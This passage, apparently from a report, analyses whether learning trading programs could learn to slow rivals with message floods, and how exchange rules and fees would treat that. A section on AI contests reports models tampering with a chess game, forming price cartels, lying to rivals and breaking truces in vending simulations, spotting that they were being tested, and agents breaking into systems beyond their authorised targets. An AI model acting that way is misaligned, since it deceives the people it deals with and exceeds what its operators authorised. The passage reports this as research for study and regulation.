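Chance could explain the extra profit, because daily profits varied by nearly $1,900 around the average. If the trials were independent, a difference of $270 or more in either direction would occur by luck about one time in six. Byrd also tested the trader on the same hour of data it had trained on, so it could have benefited from memorizing patterns in that hour. A simple check would be to rerun the experiment with the posts in random order. If the extra profit remained, the posts would not have been the cause.

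### What the simulators leave out

Together, these experiments are good evidence that profit-seeking programs can learn to manipulate prices when the market rewards it. The programs did this by changing what others believed or had to pay. None of the experiments tested whether a program would learn to slow a rival down.

| Study | What the program chooses | Time between choices | Delays | Limit on how many messages the system can handle |
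|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martínez-Miranda and colleagues | A move on the grid | Not specified | None | None |
| Cartea and colleagues | One order | 0.5 to 5 seconds | Others react one step later | None |
| Tsaknaki and colleagues | How much to buy or sell | One of 21 steps | None | None |
| Byrd (2025) | How much to trade, and the tone of a post | About 30 seconds | For communication and computing | None described |

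No program in these studies learned quote stuffing, but that isn't evidence that programs wouldn't learn it, because none of them could delay rivals by sending more messages. Byrd's simulator comes closest to allowing this, since orders take time to arrive, but its program acts only twice a minute and has no way to send more messages. In the other studies, extra messages wouldn't have delayed anyone. Dou's speculators influence others through the price, and an agent with assets tied to a benchmark gains from moving the benchmark price, however quickly its rivals learn about it.

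*Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) describes an experiment in which learning programs made prices noisier by trying out different trades. The noise made it harder for the others to learn which of their own trades had worked. When many programs traded together, they made less money than they could have with full knowledge of the market. This harm was a side effect of learning, and it also affected the programs that caused it. It would count as degrading a rival only if a program learned to add noise because doing so hurt the others more than itself.

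A proper test of flooding would need an exchange that can process only so many messages per second, rivals that need time to read each one, and a learning program that can choose how many orders to send and cancel. Each message should have a small cost, so that the program doesn't send thousands for no reason. Researchers could train the same program in a second market with unlimited capacity. If it sent bursts only in the first market, and mostly just before it raced a rival for a trade, it would have learned to clog the queue.

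Flooding might be easier to learn than inflating a bubble, because it takes a single action and the reward arrives almost immediately. If, as before, a flood raises the program's chance of winning an average London race, worth £2, from 50% to 80%, about 40 races, half with a flood, would be enough to distinguish the benefit from luck. A large London stock had that many races in under an hour in 2015. If the flood raised the chance only to 56%, it would take about 1,100 races, or two days. A learning program would probably need many more races because it would also be trying other actions, but it could gather them from hundreds of stocks.

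## Learning systems that disabled an opponent instead of outplaying it

None of the simulated trading programs could slow a rival by sending more messages. In games and contests outside finance, some learning systems could disable an opponent and learned to do so. These cases help show what a trading program would need in order to discover an attack on a network, a queue or a rival's software.

### A move too far away to store

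In 1997, graduate students at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play noughts and crosses on an infinite board, where five in a row won. Most of the programs searched through possible moves. One was a neural network produced by simulated evolution, which keeps the most successful variants and makes altered copies of them.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a game-playing network that won many games by immediately playing a move extremely far away. The other programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

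A program that stores every square between the centre and a move a million squares up and a million across needs room for a trillion squares. At one byte each, that is a terabyte, far more than a student's computer had in 1997. The network only had to output two large numbers to make such a move, which was easy because its outputs grew exponentially with their inputs. Raising an input from 2 to 14 raises the output from about 7 to 1.2 million.

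Evolution could have favoured this move only if opponents crashed while the network was still evolving. Against a program that stored only the occupied squares, the move would have wasted a turn.

Lehman and colleagues also describe evolved programs that broke the test instead of an opponent. In one experiment, programs scored well if their output matched target files. One program deleted those files, and then it and all its peers received perfect scores. The deletion therefore gave it no advantage over them, whereas the distant move helped only the network that played it.

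### Knocking out the competition for apples

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues put two learning agents in a simple video game called Gathering. An agent received a reward of 1 for each apple it collected, and a new apple appeared in the same place after a delay. Each agent could also fire a beam. Two hits removed the other agent from the game for a while but earned no direct reward.

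The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a hit kept an agent out of the game, then trained the agents for 40 million steps. The agents fired more when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the rival for longer.

Suppose 20 apples appear every 100 steps and two agents share them equally. If one agent removes the other for 50 steps and can collect everything by itself, it gets five extra apples for the few steps it spent aiming and firing. If there are more apples than both agents can pick, an agent gains nothing by removing the other.

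This is good evidence that a program can learn to remove a rival without any reward for doing so. The agents fired more when the rival's absence lasted longer, which would be hard to explain if they were firing out of habit. Leibo and colleagues counted shots relative to the time both agents were playing, so the longer absences didn't distort the measure.

However, the agents had much less to discover than the evolved network did. The designers had provided the beam as one of eight actions, so the agents had to learn only when it was worth using. They chose actions entirely at random at the start of training, so an agent would have fired the beam about 125 times in its first game of 1,000 steps.

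Leibo and colleagues found that the payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent does better by being aggressive, but both do worse if both are aggressive than if neither is. Two traders who can each flood the other's channel for $1 face the same dilemma. Researchers have since built larger collections of such games, including *SocialJax* (2025).

### Language models in contests

A language model may have learned a tactic from its training data, so it doesn't have to discover it by trial and error. In 2025, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that some reasoning models (language models trained to work through a problem before answering) tampered with a chess game they were losing. According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), older models without this training tried something similar only after a hint that normal play wouldn't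 work.

Andon Labs, which tests AI models by having them run businesses, has held contests that are more like a market. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. In the arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can write to each other.

Inc. reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel with competing models and misled its rivals into using more expensive suppliers, while keeping its own cheap ones secret. The bad advice raised rivals' costs with very little effort, since the model only had to send an email.

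A later model, Claude Opus 5, broke 11 price truces, compared with two for a GPT model and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. A rival that trusts a truce keeps its price high and loses customers to whoever breaks it, but those customers pay less than they would if the cartel held.

The instructions in that contest also made hurting rivals more attractive than it would be to an ordinary business, because each model had to make more money than the others. With only one rival, a dollar the rival loses is worth as much to the model as a dollar it earns, as it is for a spiteful bidder with α = 1. A trader rewarded only for its own profit has no reason to harm a rival unless it receives some of the money the rival loses.

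In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compared three newer models alone and against each other. These are their average final balances over six solo runs and four arena games:

| Model | Alone | In the arena | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

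All three models earned less when they had competitors, so each could gain by weakening the others. Grok 4.7 lied to its rivals as well as to its suppliers, but still finished last in the arena, $164 behind Opus 5.5. Four games are too few to tell whether the lies helped it.

Behaviour also varied a lot between versions of the same model. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

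It is hard to know how far this would carry over to a real business, because a model may realise it is in a simulation. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2, recalled details from the paper describing it, and suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt. A model that thinks its rivals are fictional might lie to them more freely, or it might behave better because it thinks someone is watching.

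Lehman and colleagues describe a much simpler version of this problem. A researcher tested digital organisms in isolation and removed any mutants that replicated faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop replicating during it.

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models run online businesses with real money and compete to make the most profit. By early December 2026, the 15 businesses listed had made 12 sales and lost about $2,700 in total. They had little reason to attack their rivals because there were so few customers to take.

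### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that OpenAI's agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic found in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that its own models had recklessly pursued their assigned tasks. Harming a market rival was not the motive in either case.

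The incidents are still relevant to trading, because an agent told to maximise profit could also go beyond what its owner authorised. Developers can apparently make this less likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, based on one of the break-ins, that gives a model a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

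### What a program needs to discover an infrastructure attack

A program will learn to degrade a rival only if its training gives it some evidence that doing so raises its chance of winning, from *p*₀ to *p*₁, by enough to be profitable. That requires five things:

1. A shared bottleneck. The rival must depend on something with limited capacity that the program can also reach. In noughts and crosses, this was the rival's memory, which every move on the board could fill.
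2. An action that loads the bottleneck and hurts rivals more than the program itself. Otherwise *p*₁ is no higher than *p*₀.
3. A reward that depends on rivals. The program must earn more when they do badly, although its designer needn't mention them in the reward.
4. Feedback fast enough to learn from. If the benefit arrives long after the act, or along with the effects of a thousand other acts, the program may never connect them.
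5. Exploration or prior knowledge. The program must try the act by chance or already have some idea that it might work.

The Gathering agents had all of these, if the limited supply of apples counts as the bottleneck. They controlled that supply by removing the rival instead of overloading anything. In the vending contests, the models had prior knowledge and a reason to harm their rivals, but they harmed them through prices and false information.

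### Would a live exchange meet these conditions?

Exchanges have bottlenecks, such as the matching engine at Eurex and the public data feed at CME. A trader's reward also depends on its rivals, at least in races to trade at stale prices.

It is less clear that a learning program could load these bottlenecks. A program typically chooses only a side, a price and a quantity, and other software turns that choice into a valid message, so the program can't send a malformed packet. The fragments that Mosaic described at Eurex required specially programmed chips, so a program that only chose prices and quantities could not have discovered them. An exchange can also reject orders far from the current price, which prevents the nearest equivalent of the distant move in noughts and crosses.

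This objection rules out most attacks on software, but not quote stuffing, which needs only valid orders and cancellations. A narrow protocol offers little protection if there is no limit on how often the program can use it.

Discovering a flood one order at a time would still be very hard. Suppose a burst has no effect unless it contains 40 junk orders in a row, and a program chooses at random among eight actions, one of which is to send a junk order. The program would send 40 in a row about once in 10³⁶ attempts. It could build up to a flood gradually only if each extra order helped a little.

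A program that adjusts settings has a much easier task. A-Team Insight, which covers trading technology, describes systems in which fast, predictable programs execute the orders while reinforcement learning adjusts their parameters, routing and timing within set limits. Suppose one parameter sets the smallest price change that makes the fast program cancel and replace its offers. Lowering it could add thousands of messages a day. If rivals then became slower and the firm's profit rose, the learning program would keep the lower setting, and no single order would look like junk. The firm might conclude that the extra profit came from keeping its offers more up to date.

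The more serious objection is that many trading programs learn from recordings of past markets, in which rivals send their orders at the same moments whatever the program does. A flood of messages can't slow them, so *p*₁ equals *p*₀. If messages cost something in the simulation, the program learns not to send unnecessary ones. If they are free, flooding earns the same as doing nothing, so training favors neither.

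This objection is nearly decisive for a program trained only on recordings. It is weaker if the program keeps learning in a live market, or trains in a simulator where rivals need time to read messages. A firm's records of its own trading could also contain the necessary evidence. If they show that the firm won 55% of races after sending many updates and 50% otherwise, a program might learn to send more. Other traders would then have more messages to read, even if busy markets were the real cause of the difference and the extra updates gained the firm nothing.

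A trader in a live market learns the result of a race almost immediately, but penalties come much later. Regulators took about two years to penalise Michael Coscia for spoofing. In that time, a program competing in one large London stock would take part in about 270,000 races at the 2015 rate. By the time a fine arrived, it would have learned from all of them that the tactic was profitable. The designer would therefore have to include an estimated penalty in the reward from the beginning.

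Firms have good reason to limit exploration in live markets, because random orders cost money and may break exchange rules. A language model can do without exploration because it can draw on descriptions of quote stuffing and block stuffing, which have been public for years. Claude Fable 5.2's memory of the vending paper shows that models can recall specialised material about the setting they are in. Such a model is far too slow to compete in races that last a few microseconds, but it could write or configure a program fast enough to do so.

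A flood of messages is therefore more likely to come from a system that tunes settings, or from a language model that writes trading software, than from a program that learns by choosing one order at a time. People could limit the risk from the first two by capping the number of messages and checking changes before they go live. The checks would need to cover the effects on other traders as well as on the firm's own profit.

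### Trading agents in use in late 2026

Automated trading is old, but language-model agents that decide what to buy and sell only became widely available to ordinary investors in 2026. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) lists launches by the brokerage Public on 31 March, Robinhood (for shares) on 27 May, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase on 11 June, and SoFi (Composer) in late June. The launch dates don't show how many customers let an agent trade for them, or how much the agents trade.

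Robinhood treats a connected agent as a third-party tool that it doesn't control, supervise or audit, and customers accept all the risk of the agent's trades. On 23 June, seven Democratic members of Congress asked the SEC how it would police such trading and when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. They also worried that agents trained on similar data might all make the same trades at once.

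Professional trading firms are more cautious about handing decisions to AI agents. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reports that traders expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them employed for a while. *Agentic AI for XVAs still five years away, experts say* reports that practitioners thought full use of agents to adjust derivative values for credit risk and funding costs could be up to five years away. In the systems A-Team Insight describes, agents help traders set up and supervise strategies, but people keep control of the decisions.

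An ordinary investor's agent would struggle to profit from slowing a rival by a few microseconds, because its orders go through a broker and it would lose the race for a stale price even if the flood worked. The herding that the members of Congress worried about could happen without speed or a plan. If thousands of agents reacted to the same false report, as trading programs seem to have done after the Associated Press hack in 2013, their orders could clog a channel even if none of them had learned to attack it.

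## Cboe's Rule 8.23 and the law on disruptive messages

Trading programs that together clog an exchange by accident can delay other traders as badly as a firm that clogs it on purpose. US rules mostly treat the two cases differently, because they depend on what the sender intended or which risks it ignored. EU law depends more on the effect of the messages. In January 2026, Cboe Options, a Chicago exchange for options (contracts that give the right to buy or sell something at a set price), tried to define which messages it considered disruptive in its Rule 8.23. The rule was in force for only about a month, but the debate over it raised most of the hard questions about banning floods of messages.

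### Six items about infrastructure

In the text that the SEC published, Cboe requires members to submit all orders either to make genuine trades or "in good faith for legitimate purposes", whether they act for themselves or for customers. The rule then lists 11 purposes that don't qualify. Five of them cover spoofing, other misleading messages, trades that the parties have agreed to reverse, signalling to other traders, and misuse of immediate-or-cancel orders, which trade at once or disappear. The other six concern infrastructure:

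| Item | Conduct | Required state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Sending messages, or splitting an order into several | Intent to overload or delay the systems of the exchange or other traders |
| 7 | Sending messages that could disrupt those systems | Intent or recklessness |
| 8 | Sending messages that threaten orderly trading or fair execution | Intent to disrupt, or reckless disregard for the harm |
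| 9 | Repeatedly sending non-actionable messages | The purpose of reducing latency |
| 10 | Submitting incomplete, corrupted or malformed data | Intent to submit such data |
| 11 | Repeatedly preventing messages from reaching the exchange's gateway and being processed | None stated |

Item 6 requires that the sender wanted to cause a delay, and item 7 requires that the messages had the potential to cause one. Neither requires that anyone was delayed.

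Non-actionable messages are those that can't lead to a trade or a cancellation. They include corrupted messages and the heartbeats a computer sends to show that its connection still works. A firm might send them to "warm the pipes," as traders call it, because computers often process a message faster if they have just handled a similar one.

Quote stuffing normally uses valid orders and cancellations, which are actionable, so only items 6, 7 and 8 would cover it. Item 10 applies only if the sender meant the data to be malformed, whether or not they meant any harm. It therefore covers a trader who deliberately spoils an order at the last moment, even if nobody is delayed, but not one whose faulty software sends the same bytes.

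Cboe's *Disruptive Practices* (2026), a circular to members, defines "message" to cover Ethernet frames, packets and similar transmissions to the gateway. The SEC's version lacks this definition. The fragments in the Eurex dispute might fall outside it, since by Mosaic's account they never became frames. But item 10 refers to "data" instead of "messages", so Cboe could probably have applied it to the fragments.

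### How Cboe would have judged a burst

Cboe listed ten factors for deciding whether conduct broke the rule. Three concern the trader's aims, such as inducing others to trade or moving a price, and suit spoofing better than flooding. Another covers attempts to manipulate or probe the opening of trading. The remaining six are more useful for judging a flood:

- the size, number, frequency and duration of the messages
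- the trader's current and past activity
- the impact on other traders and on prices
- the impact on the exchange's systems
- general market conditions
- industry standards, including those for automated trading

Effects are relevant even where the rule requires intent. Cboe said that the volume and frequency of messages, and their impact on its systems, could support a finding that someone meant to affect latency. It also accepted that volatile markets can change how honest traders behave.

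Suppose two firms each cancel 2,000 orders in a tenth of a second. The first is a market maker with offers in hundreds of options on a share whose price has just jumped. The second cancels on a quiet morning, and similar bursts have come just before its own purchases on 30 of the past 40 days. The second firm's cancellations would be much harder to justify, even though the messages could be identical to the first firm's.

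Item 8 would have been harder to apply. Cboe proposed to judge whether trading was orderly mostly by looking at prices, for example whether consecutive prices had a rational relationship and whether options stayed in line with the shares they were based on. A delay of 10 microseconds can decide a race without disturbing these price relationships. Only one of Cboe's factors, the impact on other people's ability to trade, would cover such a delay.

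Cboe also listed six activities that would not break the rule by themselves:

- changing or cancelling a genuine order because the market has moved
- submitting an order by accident
- offering to buy and sell different quantities
- placing genuine orders before the market opens
- placing orders at several prices to get an early place in the queue, then cancelling them when the market moves
- sending messages in test products for real testing

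These exceptions apply only "absent other factors or circumstances", so a firm couldn't rely on them if the rest of its conduct looked suspicious. The exception for accidents covers an order that someone submitted unintentionally, so it might not cover a learning program that sends exactly the orders its software was built to send but has an effect nobody intended.

### Suspended after a month

Cboe filed the rule on 20 January 2026 under a procedure that lets exchanges make uncontroversial changes without prior public comment. It became operative on 19 February and also applied at a sister exchange, C2 Options. Cboe told members to review their written supervisory procedures and said the rule only put existing prohibitions into writing.

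Trading firms disagreed. The law firm Katten quotes letters from two industry groups. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA) counted "more than 30 separate items" in the rule. The Principal Traders Group, which represents firms that trade with their own money, complained of "patently vague language". Katten accuses Cboe of "regulatory bootstrapping" because Cboe had first announced many of the prohibitions in circulars, without public comment, and was now citing those circulars as proof that the rule contained nothing new.

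This complaint about procedure is fair, although it doesn't show that the prohibitions were wrong. Members had known for years that Cboe objected to some of this conduct, but had never had a formal chance to dispute the wording.

The SEC can suspend such a rule within 60 days of filing, and it did so on the 59th day, 20 March. The SEC said in its *Suspension of and Order Instituting Proceedings* (2026) that it had not reached any conclusions and would consider whether the rule protected investors, discriminated unfairly between market participants or placed an unnecessary burden on competition. Cboe had to show that the rule met the legal requirements.

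### What the firms wanted changed

SIFMA and the Principal Traders Group argued that items 6, 7 and 8 overlapped. They also objected to a requirement to assess how their messages might affect other firms' systems, which they called "neither workable nor clearly defined". They have a point, since a trader can't see what equipment its rivals use. According to Katten's *Cboe Defends Proposed Disruptive Trading Rule in Response to Industry Pushback*, Cboe accepted that the items overlapped and said it intended to refine and perhaps combine them. Cboe did not make clear whether it would drop recklessness or the need to consider other firms' systems.

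Cboe also said it would consider stating the intent requirement explicitly in items 9 and 11, though it thought that phrases such as "pattern and practice" already implied intent. It would not allow traders to send non-actionable messages to reduce latency. It also would not let them test their systems with live orders, because it already provided other ways to do so.

Cboe partly relaxed its restrictions on immediate-or-cancel orders. An earlier circular had told members not to send them in anticipation of an order that might arrive. Cboe now said a trader could send one to meet an order still on its way to the exchange. But it kept its ban on "excessive" use and refused to set a numerical limit, saying it would consider the circumstances to avoid punishing genuine orders in volatile markets. That flexibility would help an honest market maker on a busy day, but it would also make it hard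 for a programmer to know what limit to code.

### Can recklessness prove intent?

The most important disagreement was over the wording on proof of intent. CME's Rule 575, which covers disruptive practices in futures, lets the exchange find intent if a trader more likely than not intended a prohibited disruption. Cboe's version also lets the exchange find intent if the conduct "was reckless".

Under CME's rule, a trader who recklessly floods the exchange breaks the clause on reckless messages, but not the clause on messages intended to overload it. With Cboe's addition, the same trader could have broken both. Katten points out that Cboe might have punished someone for spoofing without proving that they intended to cancel the orders.

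Someone who sends a flood of messages to slow a rival intends the delay. For recklessness, Katten cites an appeals court decision that requires a risk so obvious that the person must have known of it, and so great that harm was highly probable. Someone who should have checked the software more carefully may be negligent, but negligence alone does not violate any of these clauses.

Cboe defended its wording by saying that "more likely than not intended to be disruptive" was a lower standard than recklessness. Katten rightly found this hard to understand. Cboe may have confused how certain it has to be with the state of mind it has to prove. "More likely than not" means a probability above 50%, and an exchange could apply that threshold to either intent or recklessness, so it doesn't make intent easier to prove than recklessness.

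SIFMA and the Principal Traders Group also questioned whether an exchange had legal authority to use recklessness this way. Cboe said it would consider aligning the sentence with its existing standard for starting disciplinary cases but refused to remove recklessness.

### The rule disappears

The SEC had until 1 August to decide and could extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days. Its *Notice of Designation of a Longer Period for Commission Action* (2026), issued on 30 July, extended the deadline by the full 60 days, to a final date of 30 September.

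In early August, Cboe still listed the filing as pending, with no amendments. By late November, Cboe no longer listed it as pending, approved or effective, although it listed the filings numbered immediately before and after it. The rule is therefore almost certainly not in force. If the SEC had missed its deadline, US law would have treated the rule as approved, so either Cboe withdrew it or the SEC rejected it. A withdrawal seems more likely, because the SEC normally publishes an order explaining why it rejected a rule, and none seems to have appeared. None of Cboe's later filings up to 20 November looks like a replacement.

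The failure to approve Rule 8.23 doesn't make the conduct legal at Cboe, which maintained throughout that its existing rules prohibited nearly all of it. Cboe could still discipline a member under its older requirement to follow "just and equitable principles of trade". But that phrase gives firms much less guidance than Rule 8.23 would have, and a member accused of recklessness could point out that the more specific rule was never approved.

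### Futures law, securities law and the EU

The US Commodity Exchange Act's ban on spoofing in futures covers only orders placed with the intent to cancel them. A separate clause prohibits intentional or reckless disregard for orderly trading, but only during the closing period, when exchanges set the day's official prices.

In 2013 guidance, the CFTC gave four examples of spoofing. One was submitting or cancelling orders to overload an exchange's quotation system, and another was doing so to delay someone else's trades. The other two concerned false market depth and artificial price movements. The CFTC also said that recklessness wasn't enough for spoofing.

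The CFTC can therefore treat quote stuffing in futures as spoofing without showing that it misled anyone about supply or demand. However, a trader could try to clog a queue with hundreds of small orders and be willing to have any of them filled. Those orders would match the CFTC's example, but the trader wouldn't have the intent to cancel that the statute describes.

CME's Rule 575 partly fills this gap. As Katten describes it, the rule prohibits messages meant to overload or delay systems, and separately prohibits reckless messages that could disrupt them. Both prohibitions apply whether or not the trader meant to cancel.

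For shares and options, regulators have usually pursued conduct like spoofing under the SEC's Rule 10b-5, a general ban on fraud. Katten says a violation requires an intentional misrepresentation of a material fact. The rule therefore fits false orders near the best price better than a flood of orders far from it, because the flood can slow other traders without misleading anyone about the share's value.

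Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation is mainly about effects, and a regulator doesn't have to prove that the trader intended them. Orders and cancellations can count as manipulation if they disrupt or delay a venue's trading system, or are likely to. The article also mentions overloading the order book in a way that makes genuine orders harder to identify.

Orders that cause delays breach Article 12 only if they are also likely to give misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or to produce an abnormal or artificial price, or if they affect the price through some form of deception. Suppose a flood of messages makes a rival's cancellation arrive 50 microseconds late, and the sender buys the rival's stale offer at the price already displayed. The rival has lost money, but a regulator would still have to show how the flood misled the market or distorted a price. Article 12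 is therefore less useful against pure infrastructure attacks than its wording about delays suggests.

### A program that learned to send bursts

Suppose a firm uses a learning program to decide how often its fast trading software replaces its offers. The program is rewarded for profit and has been told nothing about rivals. After several weeks, it has learned to trigger bursts of 300 valid order changes just behind its own order in a race for a stale price. At the speed of Eurex's matching engine, each burst delays everything behind it by about a millisecond. The firm's share of races won rises from 50% to 60%.

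The answers below assume that the program trades in each of these markets in turn, and that Rule 8.23 was in force.

| Rule | Before anyone at the firm notices | After managers notice and leave it running |
|---|---|---|
| US spoofing ban in futures | Probably no violation | Probably a violation, but proof could be difficult |
| CME Rule 575, intent to overload | Probably no violation | Probably a violation |
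| CME Rule 575, reckless messages | A violation only if the risk was already obvious | A violation |
| Cboe Rule 8.23 | As under CME's reckless-messages clause, but Cboe could also find intent | A violation |
| EU Article 12 | A violation if the bursts also mislead others or distort prices | The same, with a greater risk of severe penalties |

These are predictions, because no court appears to have ruled on a flood of messages that a trading program learned to send by itself. A program can't be a defendant, so any case would have to be against the firm or the people who built, launched or supervised it.

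Until someone notices the bursts, a case based on intent has the same problem as one over learned spoofing or Barr and colleagues' benchmark example, because nobody asked for the tactic. The program's training records might show that bursts led to higher rewards, but they wouldn't show that any person wanted them.

Cboe says ignorance is no defence to "intentional or reckless conduct", but a manager who didn't know about the bursts could still argue that the conduct was neither.

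A recklessness case would depend on what the firm knew before launch. Quote stuffing has been public knowledge since 2010, so a regulator could argue that letting a program control message rates without a cap was obviously risky. But if the program had behaved normally in tests, it would be hard to show that harm was highly probable. The case would be much stronger if the program had sent bursts in a simulator and the firm launched it anyway. Useful evidence would include test results, engineers' warnings, the limits the firm chose and whether other firms used stricter ones.

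An EU regulator could ignore most of this and compare how quickly other traders' messages got through with and without a burst. It would also need evidence that the bursts misled others or distorted prices. Depending on national law, the regulation can apply to people who took part in a decision to trade for the firm. If a manager approved the program before it had learned the tactic, it isn't obvious which decision that would be.

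The broker could also be liable if the program belonged to a customer, because Rule 8.23 covered members who submitted orders for customers and anyone who caused a message to be entered. A broker that had never seen the customer's program would have a good defence to an intent charge, but a weaker one if it had ignored repeated alerts about the customer's bursts.

### Once the firm knows

Now suppose an analyst shows managers that the extra wins nearly always follow bursts, and that rivals' messages arrive late at those moments. The managers leave the program running because it is profitable. From then on, the managers are choosing to keep sending the bursts, and a regulator can use the analyst's report, the managers' replies and the profits as evidence.

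This makes recklessness fairly easy to prove. Intent is also a reasonable inference, although the managers might say they kept the program because its frequent updates protected the firm from stale prices, which may be partly true. Katten notes that in fraud cases a second motive doesn't usually help a defendant who also meant to deceive. A court might apply similar reasoning to a flood of messages, but it might not, because these rules concern delay as well as deception. A criminal prosecutor would also have to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt, while an exchange needs only to find it more likely than not.

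It may be unclear when the firm learned of the pattern, which could be in a log of millions of rows for months before anyone looked. The log alone wouldn't prove that a manager understood the pattern, but deliberately switching off an alert would look very bad. So would finding the first flood and then retraining the program with the same reward and no message cap, because the risk would by then be obvious.

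Stopping the program promptly would count in the firm's favour, as it did for Coscia in Britain. The firm could still face a claim that its controls were inadequate, as Citadel Securities did in 2014.

### Should the law depend on intent or effect?

The main argument for requiring intent is that an honest burst of messages, like the one after the Associated Press hack in 2013, can have the same effect as a hostile one. Punishing firms for the messages that caused the most delay could discourage market makers from quoting in volatile markets, when other traders need them most.

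An effect test can also make one firm responsible for another's poor equipment. If any delay to a rival counted, a firm with a receiver as slow as the one Maciejewski simulated could blame whoever sent the latest burst of messages. Measuring delays only in the exchange's own queues would avoid this problem, but it would miss a flood that mainly overloaded rivals' software.

The case for an effect test is strongest for learning programs. The victim loses the same amount whether a person planned the flood of messages or a program learned to send it, and the firm that profits is best placed to study what its program does. An intent rule can also discourage the firm from studying this.

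Suppose a learned flood of messages earns a firm $1 million a year. Under a pure intent rule, a firm that never examines the pattern can keep the money with little risk, while a firm that examines it must give up the profit or risk a penalty. Under an effect rule with a 20% annual chance of a $6 million fine, the expected penalty is $1.2 million whether or not the firm examines the pattern. That is more than the flood earns, so the firm would be better off finding and stopping it. Recklessness rules reduce the problem but don't remove it, because a firm can be careless without ignoring an obvious and highly probable harm.

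Different consequences should probably require different tests. An exchange could slow or disconnect a program on evidence of delay alone, and perhaps make the firm return its gains, without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. Large fines, trading bans and prison would still require proof of recklessness or intent. This would protect rivals sooner, and an honest market maker caught up in a market-wide burst could be interrupted without risking its reputation.

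Exchanges could also send firms their measurements of the delays. A firm that carried on would then struggle to deny knowing about them. This would work less well if the program kept learning, because by the time the warning arrived, the program might have replaced bursts of 300 messages with a steadier stream that had much the same effect. The firm could then say that the warning concerned a different pattern.

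## Message limits, fees, market design and surveillance

An exchange can make a flood of messages unprofitable without establishing intent. Degrading a rival is profitable when (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *V* > *C* + *E*, where *p*₁ − *p*₀ is the increase in the attacker's chance of winning, *V* is the value of the prize, *C* is the cost of the act, and *E* is the expected penalty. Message fees raise *C*, and better surveillance raises *E*. Caps and deliberate delays can reduce *p*₁ − *p*₀, and a different kind of auction can reduce *V*.

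Fees also suit learning programs better than fines do, because a fine can take years to arrive, while a bill for messages can arrive the same day. A program will learn from the bill if the firm subtracts it from the program's reward.

### How Eurex charges for messages

Eurex introduced a fee for excessive use of its trading system when Germany passed a law on high-frequency trading in 2013. According to Eurex's *Excessive System Usage Fee* (2025), the exchange counts each firm's messages in each product every day and charges for the excess:

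fee = (messages counted − limit) × charge per message

The charge for each message over the limit is €0.05 if the firm is up to 50% over, €0.10 if it is 50% to 100% over, and €0.25 beyond that. Suppose the limit is 375,000 messages. A firm that sends 500,000 is 33% over and owes €6,250. A firm that sends 800,000 is 113% over and owes €106,250.

The limit has a fixed part, which Eurex calls the floor, and a part that grows with the firm's trading. Eurex actually applies three limits at once. These are the figures for equity index futures, for a firm that isn't a market maker, on a calm day:

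| What the limit covers | Floor | Extra messages per contract traded passively | Extra messages per contract traded aggressively |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 375,000 | 100 | 25 |
| Standard orders | 75,000 | 20 | 5 |
| Messages that don't change the public market data | 187,500 | 20 | 5 |

A firm trades passively when someone accepts an offer it already had in the book, and aggressively when it accepts someone else's. The third limit would cover an order that disappears without trading because it arrived too late to get a stale price, as well as changes to an order that end in a cancellation.

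Eurex introduced the difference between the last two columns in December 2025. In most products, each contract still earns 50 messages under the overall limit, whether the trading is passive or aggressive. In equity index and fixed income futures, passive trading now earns four times as many messages as aggressive trading. If a sniper buys 100 contracts at a stale price, it earns 2,500 extra messages, while the market maker it sniped earns 10,000.

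Market makers can also get a higher floor. They need to meet only a little over a quarter of the normal quoting requirement to qualify. The floor then depends on how long they quote and how narrow their spread is. Suppose the widest spread allowed is 10 ticks (a tick is the smallest possible price change) and a market maker averages 6.4. Eurex scores this as (10 − 6.4) ÷ (10 − 1), or 0.4, which is enough for the top band in index futures. The market maker's floor is 1.5 million messages, four times the ordinary one, if it quotes for all the required time, and 1.2 million if it quotes for 80% of it.

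Since December 2023, a volatility factor that rises in steps from 1 to 4 has also loosened the limits when markets are turbulent. Eurex bases the factor for all share-linked products on Euro Stoxx 50 index futures alone, so a market maker in one company's options gets no relief when news hits that company but the index stays calm.

This is a sensible way to discourage waste, but it is poorly suited to stopping a deliberate flood, because the limits apply to a whole day and a race lasts microseconds. A firm that trades nothing could send 187 bursts of 2,000 messages in one index future without reaching the overall limit, or 37 if every message counted as a standard order. It would pay nothing for these bursts. The next one would cost €50, because only half of it would be over the limit, and the one after that would cost €100.

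The fee also applies only to messages that reach the matching engine and get a response, so it couldn't have deterred the fragments in the Mosaic dispute. The separate limit on packets has covered such fragments since April 2026.

### A fee in the race for ten dollars

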